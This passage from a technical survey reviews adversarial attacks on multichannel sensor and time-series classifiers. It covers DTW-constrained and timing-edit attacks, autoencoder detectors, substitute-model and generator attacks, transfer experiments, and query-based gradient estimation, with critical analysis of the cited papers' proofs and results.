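The powers apply to each reading separately, and each aₖ is a table of coefficients with the same shape as the window. Setting every entry of a₁ to 1 and all higher coefficients to 0 gives an ordinary additive perturbation, a₀. The experiments used polynomials of degree 1 and 2.

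Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to reduce the sum of two losses. The first falls as the score of the attacker's chosen label rises above the others, up to a set margin. The second is the total change in the statistics. The method therefore balances similarity against reaching the chosen label, and does not enforce each εᵢ directly. The same paper derives a certified bound on the change in the statistics, within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

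In the black-box tests, Belkhouja and Doppa computed the coefficients on one CNN and tested the resulting examples on other models, without querying those models to build the attack. On WISDM and HAPT, the examples produced the chosen label at least 70% of the time in most tests against CNNs, including some adversarially trained with FGSM, PGD or CW. The attack succeeded less often against recurrent networks. On WISDM, it succeeded 50% of the time against the LSTM and 41% against the GRU, and on HAPT 37% and 43%. On Character Trajectories, a three-channel dataset with 20 classes, it succeeded less than 6% of the time against both. If any wrong label counts as success, the rate against the recurrent networks approaches 80% on most of the datasets.

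### What the theorem on polynomials proves

Belkhouja and Doppa state a theorem that polynomial transformations allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations under the same constraint. A short 2023 summary of their work describes the relation as strict containment, meaning that polynomial transformations can produce some adversarial examples that additive perturbations cannot.

For a single window, additive perturbations and arbitrary transformations can both reach every altered window that satisfies the constraint. Any altered window X′ equals X + δ, where δ = X′ − X, so an additive perturbation can reach it. The constraint applies only to the original and altered windows, not to how the attacker got from one to the other.

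One step of the proof is wrong because an additive perturbation can produce the change a₀ + β at a reading, where β collects the terms that involve the reading itself. The proof rules this out on the grounds that β depends on X and a perturbation must be constant. But β is a number once the window is fixed, so the attacker can choose δ = a₀ + β.

The argument holds when the attacker must use the same coefficients for several windows. Suppose two windows have readings of 1 and 2 at the same position. The transformation X′ = 1.1X raises them by 0.1 and 0.2, which adding the same δ to both cannot do. The theorem therefore supports using polynomials for universal attacks but not for input-specific ones.

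The published comparison of polynomial degrees covers only universal attacks. On WISDM, polynomials of degree 1 or higher worked better than adding a constant, with little further gain from degree 3 upwards. Polynomials might still help an input-specific attack by guiding the search, since changing a₁ alters large readings more than small ones, but the theorem does not cover this.

### Dynamic time warping

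L2 distance compares each reading with the one at the same time step. If a person takes the same step a tenth of a second later, the two windows can be far apart in L2 distance even though the movement is the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one reading match several neighbouring readings in the other series, and finds the alignment with the lowest total cost. It fills a table using the rule

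C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)}

where d is the cost of matching two readings. Each cell holds the lowest cost of matching the first i readings of X with the first j readings of Z.

The series X = (0, 2, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 3, 0) each have one peak, but the peak in Z comes one step later and is one unit higher. We measure the mismatch between two values by their squared difference.

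| | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ = 0 | Z₃ = 3 | Z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| X₂ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| X₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| X₄ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The cell for X₂ and Z₃ is (2 − 3)² plus the smallest of the neighbouring values 9, 4 and 0, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. The DTW distance is the value in the bottom-right cell, also 1. The best alignment matches X₁ with Z₁ and Z₂, the peak X₂ with the peak Z₃, and X₃ and X₄ with Z₄. Only the difference in peak height adds to the distance. Comparing the series step by step would give 0 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 13.

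Matching two windows step by step is one of the alignments DTW permits, so their DTW distance can never exceed their squared L2 distance. A limit on DTW distance therefore allows every window that the same limit on squared L2 distance allows, plus some that are further away in L2. Belkhouja and colleagues prove this and count it in favour of DTW. But a larger set only gives the attacker more options, and the proof does not show that the extra windows keep their true label. The evidence that they do is a plot of one dataset, Synthetic Control, in which the classes form clearer groups under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

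A full DTW table has T² cells, so computing one at every step of an attack would be slow. DTW-AR, the attack by Belkhouja and colleagues, picks one random alignment and reduces the distance along it. This distance is never lower than the DTW distance, so keeping it small keeps the DTW distance small. The loss also falls as the Euclidean distance from the original grows, which moves the search towards examples that an L2 limit would exclude. On five datasets, including heart and epilepsy recordings, the attack produced the chosen label for every input on the network used to compute the examples. It also worked in most tests on a network with a different architecture that the attacker never queried.

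Some DTW alignments match a few readings in one series with many in the other. Belkhouja and colleagues found that these produced signals unlike the original, so they excluded the most extreme alignments. Other failures are harder to exclude. DTW largely ignores timing, so the series (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 0) have a DTW distance of zero even though the peak lasts twice as long in the second. Timing can determine the label. Jogging differs from walking partly in pace, and an irregular heartbeat differs from a regular one in the spacing of the beats.

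### How the measures rank the same changes

The table below shows four changes to the series (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) and the measured size of each. DTW uses squared differences, as above.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Roughness | Change in mean | Change in standard deviation | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to every value | 6 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Add and subtract 0.5 in turn | 6 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
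| Add 1 to the fifth value | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Move the peak one step later | 2 | 4.24 | 3 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the peak is by far the largest change in L2 size and roughness, but it does not affect DTW or the two statistics. A steady offset and jitter of the same size have the same L0, L2, L∞ and DTW values.

### Edits to timing

Tamura and colleagues built an attack from changes like the one in the last row. Each round inserts a new point halfway between two neighbouring points and deletes a point elsewhere, so the series stays the same length. Inserting a zero before the peak in the series above and deleting one after it moves the peak one step later. The attack uses the network's internal responses to estimate how strongly each time step supports the current label. It deletes points where support is strongest and inserts new ones where it is weakest, repeating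 until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

For handwriting, a change counts as small if the written character still looks the same. Tamura and colleagues drew the original and altered characters as images and compared them using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. On handwritten digits, the timing attack scored 0.746, while six of the seven attacks that add noise scored below 0.6. The seventh, CW, was about as hard to see as the timing attack but barely affected other networks. A Transformer network that the attacker had never accessed still recognised 97.1% of the digits after CW, but only 68.8% after the timing edits. Some characters changed label after a single insertion and deletion. They have not yet tested whether human readers find the altered writing natural.

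These edits are hard to see in a drawing because a stroke looks the same however fast the pen moved. A motion sensor's output has no equivalent picture that leaves out the timing. At 50 Hz, one edit shifts part of the window by 20 milliseconds, which is probably within the normal variation of a person's movements. Many edits in the same stretch would change the pace of the movement, and possibly the true label. Each edit also affects every channel at once, so an attacker who can change only some channels would put them out of sync with the others.

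### Detection as a test of smallness

A program can check a sensor trace even if no person reads it. A UWave gesture has 945 values, but an arm cannot move in 945 independent ways. Ding and colleagues argue that natural time series therefore occupy a thin region of the input space, whose dimension d is far below the total D. A small change in an arbitrary direction will usually move a series out of this region. If the region is roughly flat nearby, on average d/D of a random perturbation's squared length lies within it, or about 1% when d is 10 and D is 945. Adversarial perturbations are not random, but ordinary gradient methods do nothing to keep them in the region.

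Ding and colleagues support the argument with a formula that contradicts it. They say that the share of the region that adversarial examples cover is proportional to (2π/(D − d))^(d/2), and that this share falls as d gets smaller. For D = 945, however, the expression rises from about 10⁻⁵⁴ when d is 50 to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ when d is 5. The basic geometric argument does not depend on the formula.

Engineers can use an autoencoder to test whether a window lies in the natural region. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Engineers train it only on clean data, so it learns to rebuild natural patterns and tends to do badly on anything else. A detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold by deciding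 how many false alarms on clean data are acceptable.

Ding and colleagues write that a simple autoencoder can filter out more than 95% of adversarial examples, citing *RADAR* by Wang, Tang and colleagues. *RADAR* studied a network that predicts whether a patient will die, using hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, and its abstract gives the figure as more than 90%. Its detector is also more complex than a simple autoencoder. It has recurrent layers that read the record in both directions, and it also tests whether the target model's prediction changes when the model receives the autoencoder's reconstruction of the record, and how uncertain the new prediction is.

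*RADAR* gives 95% as an example of the share of clean records that each test might let through. With three tests at that setting, between 5% and 15% of clean records would raise an alarm. A wearable that classifies one window every 1.28 seconds would then produce at least 140 false alarms an hour, so a high detection rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

Ding and colleagues' own results on UWave are closer to wearable sensing. Averaged over five classifiers, their autoencoder detected 68.6% of FGSM examples and 59.8% of PGD examples. It detected every example from NES and SPSA, two attacks that estimate gradients from the target model's outputs, but only 14.3% from BlackTreeS. The rate for FGSM ranged from 25.0% on one recurrent network to 95.5% on a CNN. Detection therefore depends heavily on both the attack and the classifier. Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues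 (2020) detect FGSM and BIM examples as outliers, using measures from information theory and chaos theory instead of reconstruction error.

*RADAR* includes an attack modified to evade a detector. The attack adds a term meant to make the altered record follow the distribution of clean data. But this term depends only on the Euclidean distance between the altered record and its original, so it is another way of keeping the L2 size of the change small.

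Detectors test whether a signal looks natural, but a signal can look natural without keeping its true label. If an attacker replays an old recording of sitting, the signal contains nothing unnatural for an autoencoder to detect. A detector can also flag a genuine but unusual movement because its training data contained nothing like it.

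## Attacks made on a substitute model

A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients on the target model, but can train a second network to reproduce its outputs. The attacker computes adversarial examples on this substitute model and sends them to the target model, hoping that they transfer. Papernot and colleagues developed the approach for image classifiers, training their substitute on synthetic inputs labeled by the target model.

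### Building a substitute from sensor data

In a 2020 study, Belkhouja and Doppa adapted the procedure to sensor systems and called their version MTS-AdLens. According to Belkhouja's dissertation, the attacker first collects windows of sensor data, either by eavesdropping on the target system or by using similar sensors.

If this produces too few windows, the attacker synthesises more. One method averages randomly chosen windows under dynamic time warping (DTW), because an ordinary average blurs signals that are out of step. For example, the step-by-step average of (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0) is (0, 1, 1.5, 0), which has a lower, wider peak than either series. DTW averaging starts from a provisional average, such as the first series, and uses DTW to match each series' readings to it. Each value in the average is then replaced by the mean of the readings matched to it. Here the two peaks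 match, so the result is (0, 2.5, 0, 0), which has a single narrow peak. The algorithm repeats the matching and averaging until the average converges.

The other method applies FGSM or PGD to recorded windows with a very small ε, assuming that the true label stays the same. FGSM and PGD both need gradients, so the attacker must have a first network to compute them on.

Next, the attacker sends every window to the target model and stores the label it returns. These labels do not have to be true, because the substitute only has to learn to imitate the target model. For example, a blend of walking and sitting has no true label, but the target model will still assign one, and the substitute must learn to give the same label. If the target model gives a window and its slightly altered copy different labels, a boundary between two classes runs between them, and the substitute can learn where it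 lies.

This stage needs one query per window, so a substitute trained on 5,000 windows requires 5,000 queries, compared with about a million for the main attack by Chathoth and Lee. A device that classifies one window every 1.28 seconds would answer the 5,000 queries in less than two hours.

The attacker splits the labelled windows into a training set and a validation set, and trains the substitute on the training set. Belkhouja and Doppa trained several CNNs with different architectures and kept the best one. The attacker uses the validation set to measure how often the substitute agrees with the target model, and MTS-AdLens also uses it to rank the channels by importance. High agreement does not guarantee a successful attack, because two networks can give every validation window the same label and still have different decision boundaries between those windows, where adversarial examples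 lie.

Finally, the attacker computes perturbations on the substitute and sends the altered windows to the target model. If the label does not change, the attacker can raise ε and try again. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this always succeeds eventually, because nobody can tell by looking at a sensor trace that something is wrong. But their histogram of the smallest ε that worked has a bin for values above 10. Depending on how they scaled the data, changes that large may replace the original movement instead of disguising it.

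To test whether imitating the target model helped, they also transferred adversarial examples from a network that had not learned from the target's outputs. When the attacker could change only some of the channels, examples from the substitute trained on those outputs were more effective.

### Training a network to produce perturbations

An attacker with a substitute can run FGSM or PGD separately on each window. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi instead trained a second network, a generator, that takes a window and outputs an altered version. This design, called an adversarial transformation network, came from work on images by Baluja and Fischer. The generator g learns by minimising

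L = β · Lₓ(g(x), x) + L_y(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where f is the classifier under attack and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term measures the distance between the altered window and the original. The second compares the classifier's output for the altered window with a desired output r. A larger β favours smaller changes over more reliable ones.

Karim and colleagues set the chosen label's probability in the desired output to 1.5 times the current highest one, leave the others alone, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives a window 0.62 for walking, 0.35 for climbing stairs and 0.03 for sitting, and the attacker wants "sitting". The 0.03 becomes 0.93, and after rescaling the desired output is 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49. Sitting now comes first, but the other labels keep their order, so this target should require less distortion of the signal than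 a probability of 1 for sitting.

The generator also receives the gradient of the chosen label's probability with respect to the window. The gradient shows which readings most affect that probability, but the attacker needs a differentiable classifier to compute it, both when training the generator and when using it.

A black-box attacker gets these gradients from a substitute trained by knowledge distillation, which engineers normally use to compress a large network into a small one. The small network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of the large one (the teacher). Dividing the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" before the softmax makes the smaller probabilities easier to learn from. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at a temperature of 1, but 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 at the temperature of 10 that Karim and colleagues used.

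Most of this advantage disappears under label-only access. The teacher outputs only "walking", without showing that climbing stairs ranked second, so distillation amounts to ordinary training on the target model's labels.

Some classifiers have no gradients, so even a white-box attacker needs a student network to run a gradient attack on them. One example is one-nearest-neighbour classification with DTW, which gives each series the label of the closest training series. Karim and colleagues attacked this classifier and a convolutional network, using the same small convolutional student for both.

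### What the substitute costs the attacker

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) applied the method to 18 datasets with 2 to 28 channels. As in the single-channel experiments, they trained the student and generator on half of each dataset's test portion. In the black-box version, the student learned only from the target model's labels.

The attacks on the substitute model were compared with white-box attacks on the same classifiers. The table gives the number of successful adversarial examples on UWave, the dataset of arm gestures, and the total for all 18 datasets.

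| Target model | Access | Source of the gradients | UWave | All 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | White-box | the target model itself | 166 | 3,018 |
| Convolutional network | Black-box | student trained on labels | 11 | 245 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | White-box | student trained on probabilities and true labels | 52 | 858 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | Black-box | student trained on labels | 34 | 1,015 |

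Using a student against the convolutional network cut the number of successes to about a twelfth. More than half of the remaining 245 came from a single dataset of handwritten digits. Both attackers had to use a student against the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the white-box attacker's richer information made no consistent difference. The drop in successes seems to come mainly from using another model's gradients, and less from training the student on labels alone.

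These counts cannot be converted into success rates. The half of the UWave test set used for training contains only 160 gestures, so the 166 successes must come from a larger set. On UWave, the mean squared change was 0.249 for the white-box attack on the convolutional network and 0.016 for the black-box attack, so some of the white-box advantage may come from larger perturbations.

The choice of target label also affected the results. Harford and colleagues trained each generator to produce one fixed label, but counted any wrong label as a success. On a small heart-rhythm dataset, the white-box attack on the convolutional network succeeded once when it targeted the first label and 13 times when it targeted the second.

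### Later generators

In *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2021) replaced the generator with a variational autoencoder to make the altered signals more convincing. This network compresses a window into a range of possible codes instead of a single one, then builds the altered window from a code in that range. They report a higher share of successful examples on 30 multichannel datasets.

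Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered windows from real ones. The generator must then fool both the classifier and the discriminator. The distance term in the earlier method treats all changes of the same size alike, whereas a discriminator can learn to penalise those that look unnatural. In tests on three datasets, against a classifier with recurrent and convolutional layers, the attack succeeded more often with a similar mean squared change. The work was presented at a conference in December 2023, before its 2025 publication.

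Speed was the main aim of Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, published in August 2026. Their generator G produces the perturbation directly:

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no value changes by more than ε. Once the generator is trained, the attacker replaces tanh with the sign function, which moves every value by exactly ε, as FGSM does. A single pass through the generator then replaces the repeated gradient calculations of BIM. GRAW, the attack on Wi-Fi sensing, uses the same principle to keep up with a live signal.

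GENADA has been tested only on single-channel data with two classes, so the results provide no direct evidence about multichannel sensors. Targeted and untargeted attacks are also the same in these tests, since there is only one wrong label. For each combination of dataset and classifier, Baronov and colleagues report the best result from several generators. The single-step version changed the label of 71–87% of windows on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, but only 19–66% on PowerCons, which records household electricity use. The value of ε was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data.

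The attack is described as black-box, but this applies only after the generator has been trained. The standard generator learns by backpropagation through the target model. A second version learns to copy perturbations already computed by BIM, which also needs the target model's gradients. An attacker without access to those gradients would have to train either version on a substitute model.

Baronov and colleagues also report that generators remained effective when their architecture differed from the classifier's. This result gives little evidence about transfer if the generators were trained against the classifier they attacked. A harder test would use a generator trained against one classifier to attack a different one that played no part in its training.

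### TSFool: a substitute that shows where to attack

*TSFool* uses an imitation of the target model but takes no gradients from it. The target is a recurrent network, whose memory at each time step is called its hidden state. The imitation is a weighted finite automaton, a simpler model that moves between a fixed set of states according to the value of each reading. The attacker derives these states, and the probabilities of moving between them, by observing the network's hidden states.

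The attacker then looks for windows that the automaton labels correctly and the network does not. For example, the network might label a window of walking as "climbing stairs" while the automaton labels it as walking. The attacker finds the most similar walking window that the network labels correctly. Since the network gives these two windows different labels, its decision boundary must pass between them.

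The attack moves the correctly labelled window towards the mislabelled one, querying the network at points along the way to narrow down where the label changes. It stops just before that point and adds a little noise at randomly chosen time steps to change the label. Because both windows are real recordings of the same activity, the altered window is more likely to keep its true label than one altered by following a gradient.

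Wang and colleagues call the method "gray-box" because building the automaton may require some of the network's internal information, depending on how the network runs. It therefore falls between a substitute attack and one that searches by querying the target model.

On ten single-channel datasets, TSFool had an average success rate of 87.76%, compared with 19.54% for an ordinary substitute attack. The substitute attack's examples had an average Camouflage Coefficient of 1.20, which means they were relatively closer to the wrong class than to their own, while TSFool's averaged 0.81. TSFool achieved similar results on the one multichannel dataset tested.

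The comparison favours TSFool in one respect, because TSFool chooses windows near a known mistake, while the other attacks had to alter every test window. TSFool also needs correctly labelled data and a target model that already makes errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. They report that TSFool remained competitive in further tests, including some with a version that does not choose its windows.

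They say other attacks are weak partly because recurrence prevents direct differentiation of the network. That is too strong, since engineers routinely train recurrent networks by computing gradients through all the time steps. In their own results, white-box gradient attacks succeeded 70% to 84% of the time. Poor transfer explains the substitute attack's low score better than a lack of usable gradients does.

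### Transfer between types of model

Sah and Ghasemzadeh made the most detailed study of transfer in wearable sensing. Their attacker has full access to a source model and uses it to attack a separate target model. Unlike the attacker in MTS-AdLens, theirs does not train the source model on the target's outputs, so the experiments measure how well adversarial examples transfer between independently trained models.

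The first experiment changed only the type of model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed adversarial examples on a small neural network and tested them on five other classifiers trained on the same data. They allowed changes of up to ε = 0.5 on data scaled from −1 to 1, and used "sitting" as the target label for targeted attacks. The table shows the success rates of BIM on UCI HAR.

| Model tested | Untargeted | Targeted |
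|---|---|---|
| Neural network (source) | 99.81% | 99.32% |
| Support vector machine | 84.78% | 35.00% |
| Logistic regression | 84.12% | 40.02% |
| Random forest | 89.79% | 41.59% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.33% | 27.56% |
| Decision tree | 85.98% | 25.01% |

Untargeted examples transferred well to all five, even though a decision tree works very differently from a neural network. Targeted examples lost more than half their effect. The results were weaker on Daily Log, a dataset seven people recorded with phones and smartwatches during their normal routines. There, BIM examples fooled the support vector machine 52.11% of the time in untargeted attacks and 0.09% in targeted ones.

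These models classified 45 statistical features calculated from each window, not the raw window, and the attack changed the features directly. Real features constrain one another. For example, a window's standard deviation cannot exceed its range. An altered set of features may therefore not correspond to any possible signal, so an attacker who controls only the sensor readings may be unable to produce it.

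An attack's success on the source model was a poor predictor of its transfer to other models. The CW attack fooled the source network every time, but its examples fooled the support vector machine only 7.57% of the time. CW searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its examples end up just past the source model's boundary, and a model with a slightly different boundary can classify them correctly. This matches the handwriting experiments of Tamura and colleagues, in which CW barely affected other networks.

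The type of source model also affects how well examples transfer. Examples computed on a decision tree transferred poorly, and fooled even the tree itself less often than examples computed on the neural network did. Examples computed for a nearest-neighbour classifier transferred well, fooling the neural network 77.35% of the time. But kernel substitution, the method used to compute them, uses FGSM and therefore needs a differentiable stand-in for the classifier.

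### Transfer between people and body positions

For the remaining experiments, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used raw accelerometer windows and gave the source and target models the same convolutional architecture. Only the training data differed. They tested ε values of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9.

One study tested transfer between people by randomly dividing the participants in each dataset into two groups and training one model on each group. Untargeted examples transferred well on UCI HAR and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, while targeted examples mostly failed to transfer on all three. The target model's accuracy on the source group's unaltered windows followed a similar pattern, at 81% on MHEALTH, 62% on UCI HAR and 34% on Daily Log.

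The next experiment compared the three sensor positions in MHEALTH.

| Source → target | Untargeted success | Targeted success ("sitting") |
|---|---|---|
| Chest → ankle | 0–40% | almost 0% |
| Wrist → chest | up to more than 90% | up to 80% |
| Ankle → wrist | up to 98% | about 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh suggest that adversarial examples transfer better between sensors that are close together on the body. This fits the targeted results but not the untargeted ones, where transfer from ankle to wrist worked as well as transfer from wrist to chest. They tested each pair in only one direction, and three pairs are too few to separate the effect of distance from other differences between the positions.

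These scores also don't match the study's formula, which counts any label other than the true one as a success. The ankle model correctly labelled only 18.75% of chest windows before any attack. By that formula, unaltered windows would already have a success rate of about 81%, yet the reported scores start near zero. Sah and Ghasemzadeh must have used a different rule, perhaps counting only windows that the target model had originally labelled correctly. If so, the chest-to-ankle result is based on fewer than a fifth of the windows.

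The experiment also differs from a likely attack. It sends altered chest recordings to a model trained on ankle data. That model already mislabels most chest recordings, so an attacker who could send them would rarely need to alter them. The study did not test the case where an attacker has taken over an ankle sensor and would need to alter its readings using a model trained on chest data.

### Transfer between datasets

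Transfer between datasets most closely resembles an attack on another company's product, because the people, devices, sensor positions and processing can all differ. Sah and Ghasemzadeh report two pairs of datasets in detail. The table shows the untargeted success rates of FGSM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that steadies its direction by accumulating gradients from earlier steps.

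| ε | UCI HAR → MHEALTH, FGSM | UCI HAR → MHEALTH, MIM | Daily Log → UCI HAR, FGSM | Daily Log → UCI HAR, MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 11.80% | 8.51% |
| 0.25 | 0.85% | 0.97% | 27.88% | 20.32% |
| 0.5 | 11.96% | 13.09% | 51.20% | 41.32% |
| 0.9 | 36.15% | 40.23% | 82.52% | 74.73% |

Untargeted attacks transferred from UCI HAR to MHEALTH scored at most 40.23%, and every targeted attack scored 0%. The best targeted score from Daily Log to UCI HAR was 11.70%, at the smallest ε. For most methods, larger changes lowered the targeted score and raised the untargeted one, so the extra distortion mostly pushed windows towards labels the attacker had not chosen.

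The highest scores depend on very large changes. On data scaled from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.9 is almost half the full range. On an accelerometer channel that originally ran from −2 g to 2 g, that is a change of 1.8 g, which could make an upright phone appear to be upside down. The study has no comparison with random changes of the same size, so some of the apparent transfer may be the effect of heavy distortion.

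At ε = 0.1, MIM fooled the UCI HAR source model 86.79% of the time, but when transferred to the MHEALTH model, the attack succeeded only 0.19% of the time.

### Why MTS-AdLens and the UWave result disagree

Belkhouja and Doppa concluded that substitute models make effective attacks possible. Ding and colleagues, who developed the BlackTreeS attack, measured a success rate of only 2.3% for a substitute attack on UWave. MTS-AdLens was not tested on UWave, so the two results cannot be compared directly. Differences in goals, architectures and data could explain much of the gap.

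The goals differ most clearly in the size of the change they allow. MTS-AdLens accepts any wrong label and lets the attacker keep raising ε. Ding and colleagues focused on attacks that escape detection, which on UWave required an L2 size below 0.08. Harford and colleagues' black-box attack on the UWave convolutional network had a mean squared change of 0.016. Over 945 values, that is an L2 size of about 3.9, nearly 50 times the detection limit, although the two studies may have scaled the data differently. Even with changes that large and any wrong label counted as a success, the attack succeeded only 11 times, so a rate of 2.3% under a much tighter limit would not be surprising.

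Architecture probably matters as well. In MTS-AdLens, both the target and the substitute are CNNs, and the attacker chooses the best of several substitutes. Ding and colleagues studied five classifiers, including recurrent networks. Other results suggest that adversarial examples transfer less well between CNNs and recurrent networks. Belkhouja and Doppa computed TSA-STAT examples on a CNN, and these were less successful against recurrent networks than against other CNNs. The substitute attack that averaged 19.54% in the TSFool experiments also targeted recurrent networks.

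MTS-AdLens also had more favourable data. For its unrestricted attacks, Belkhouja and Doppa divided the WISDM training data between the target model and the substitute, so the attacker's data came from the same collection, with the same kind of phone in the same position. The attacker could also add synthetic windows. UWave is much smaller. In the experiments by Harford and colleagues, the attacker has half of its test set, or 160 gestures, to learn the boundaries between eight classes.

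The two findings are therefore compatible. A substitute attack can work well when the attacker has data like the target's, accepts any wrong label and can make large changes. The 2.3% result is a better guide to attacks that must stay small enough to avoid detection. Researchers would need to run MTS-AdLens on UWave with the same classifiers and a fixed limit on the size of the change to find out how much each factor contributes.

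## Attacks that learn from the classifier's answers

A substitute attack fails when the substitute's decision boundaries differ from the target model's. An attacker who can send queries can avoid this problem by attacking the target directly. If the target returns class scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. An attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary between two classes and move along it.

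Queries to the classifier are the main resource these attacks use. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts a score-based attack as successful only if it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of queries, called the query budget.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked image classifiers by estimating the gradient one value at a time. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values, without derivatives. To estimate the slope at value i, the attacker sends one query with that value raised by a small step h and another with it lowered by h:

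ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) ÷ 2h

The vector eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, so each query changes a single reading. The attacker computes the loss f from the scores. For an untargeted attack, it is essentially

f(x) = log p(correct label) − log p(most likely wrong label)

and the attack succeeds once f falls below zero.

Suppose the classifier gives a window of walking data a probability of 0.62 for walking and 0.35 for climbing stairs. Then f is log(0.62 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.572. If raising one reading by 0.01 changes f to 0.569, and lowering it by 0.01 changes f to 0.575, the estimated slope is (0.569 − 0.575) ÷ 0.02 = −0.3, so the attacker should raise the reading to reduce f. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives one class almost all the probability. They also note that rough estimates are good enough, since FGSM uses only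 the signs of the gradient.

At two queries per value, one full gradient for a window of 384 values takes 768 queries, and 50 steps of BIM would take 38,400. For an Opportunity window of 3,210 values, a single gradient takes 6,420 queries.

ZOO therefore picks one value at random, estimates its slope with two queries and changes it immediately, without estimating the full gradient first. The Adam optimiser sets the size of the change using running averages of earlier slopes. For large images, ZOO starts with a coarse perturbation that has few adjustable values and refines it later. It also picks values more often from regions that have already changed a lot.

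### Probing all the values at once

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced the single-value probe with a random change to the whole input:

g = b · (f(x + βu) − f(x)) ÷ β · u

Here u is a random direction of length 1, β is the size of the probe and b is a scaling factor. Once the attacker knows f(x), each estimate needs only one more query, however many values the input has. But one probe measures the slope in only one direction. For a window of 384 values, a random direction captures on average 1/384 of the gradient's squared length. Averaging over several directions gives a better estimate but requires another query for each direction. AutoZOOM uses one direction until it finds an adversarial example, then averages over more directions while it reduces the perturbation.

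AutoZOOM also searches over a smaller perturbation and enlarges it to full size, either by interpolation or with part of an autoencoder. On a three-channel sensor window of 128 time steps, an attacker could choose changes at 32 steps and interpolate them to 128, which would cut the number of adjustable values from 384 to 96. On three image datasets, AutoZOOM needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO. The NES and SPSA attacks also probe all values at once. NES adds Gaussian noise, while SPSA randomly raises or lowers each value by the same amount.

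Later estimators use each query more efficiently. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced ZoAR, which makes the estimates less noisy. Against a small network that recognises handwritten digits, ZoAR succeeded in about a sixth as many iterations as the basic method. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) describes an estimator that reuses earlier queries to estimate curvature as well as slope. It was on average 22 times faster than the basic method, but this was measured on four mathematical test functions, not on a classifier.

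An attacker can also skip gradient estimation. SimBA tries a small step in one direction and keeps it if the loss improves. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, then moves on to another direction if that fails too. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested SimBA and ZOO on large pretrained models that forecast future values instead of assigning labels. ZOO was the weakest attack, but it had only 500 queries per input. The paper's version of ZOO needs one query per value plus one for the unaltered series, so 500 queries cover fewer than four full gradient estimates for a 128-value series. By comparison, PGD, the white-box attack, had 300 gradient steps.

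SimBA was usually weaker than PGD too, except against TimeMoE, a model that sends its input through a few of its many subnetworks. SimBA raised TimeMoE's errors more than PGD did on all eight datasets, perhaps because this routing disrupts the gradients that PGD needs. SimBA worked better when each step changed a wavelet, a short wave-like pattern, rather than a single reading.

### Adapting ZOO to multichannel signals

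In *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2022) made three changes to ZOO and tested them on ten combinations of dataset and network, using recordings of speech, brain activity, human movement and driving. All the attacks were targeted, and the researchers tried every wrong label in turn. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries, enough to estimate 1,000 slopes at two queries each.

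Ada-ZOO changes the step h. Chen and colleagues fixed it at 0.0001, but Shen and colleagues found that this often gave an estimated slope of exactly zero, which gives the attacker no information. In their trials, attacks with fixed steps of 2 to 10 usually succeeded more often.

They blame the zeros on ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their loss function may be another cause, because the formula they print uses probabilities without the logarithm. If a network gives walking a probability of 0.9999, changing one reading by 0.0001 may change that probability by only about 10⁻⁸. Networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, which are not precise enough near 1 to represent such a small difference.

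Ada-ZOO starts with a larger step and reduces it whenever a slope is zero, for example from 6 to 4, 2 and then 0.0001. This is odd, because a zero slope calls for a larger step. In the main experiments the starting step was 0.1, and under the published procedure the first zero would reduce it straight to 0.0001. The improvement therefore probably comes more from the larger starting step than from the adaptation.

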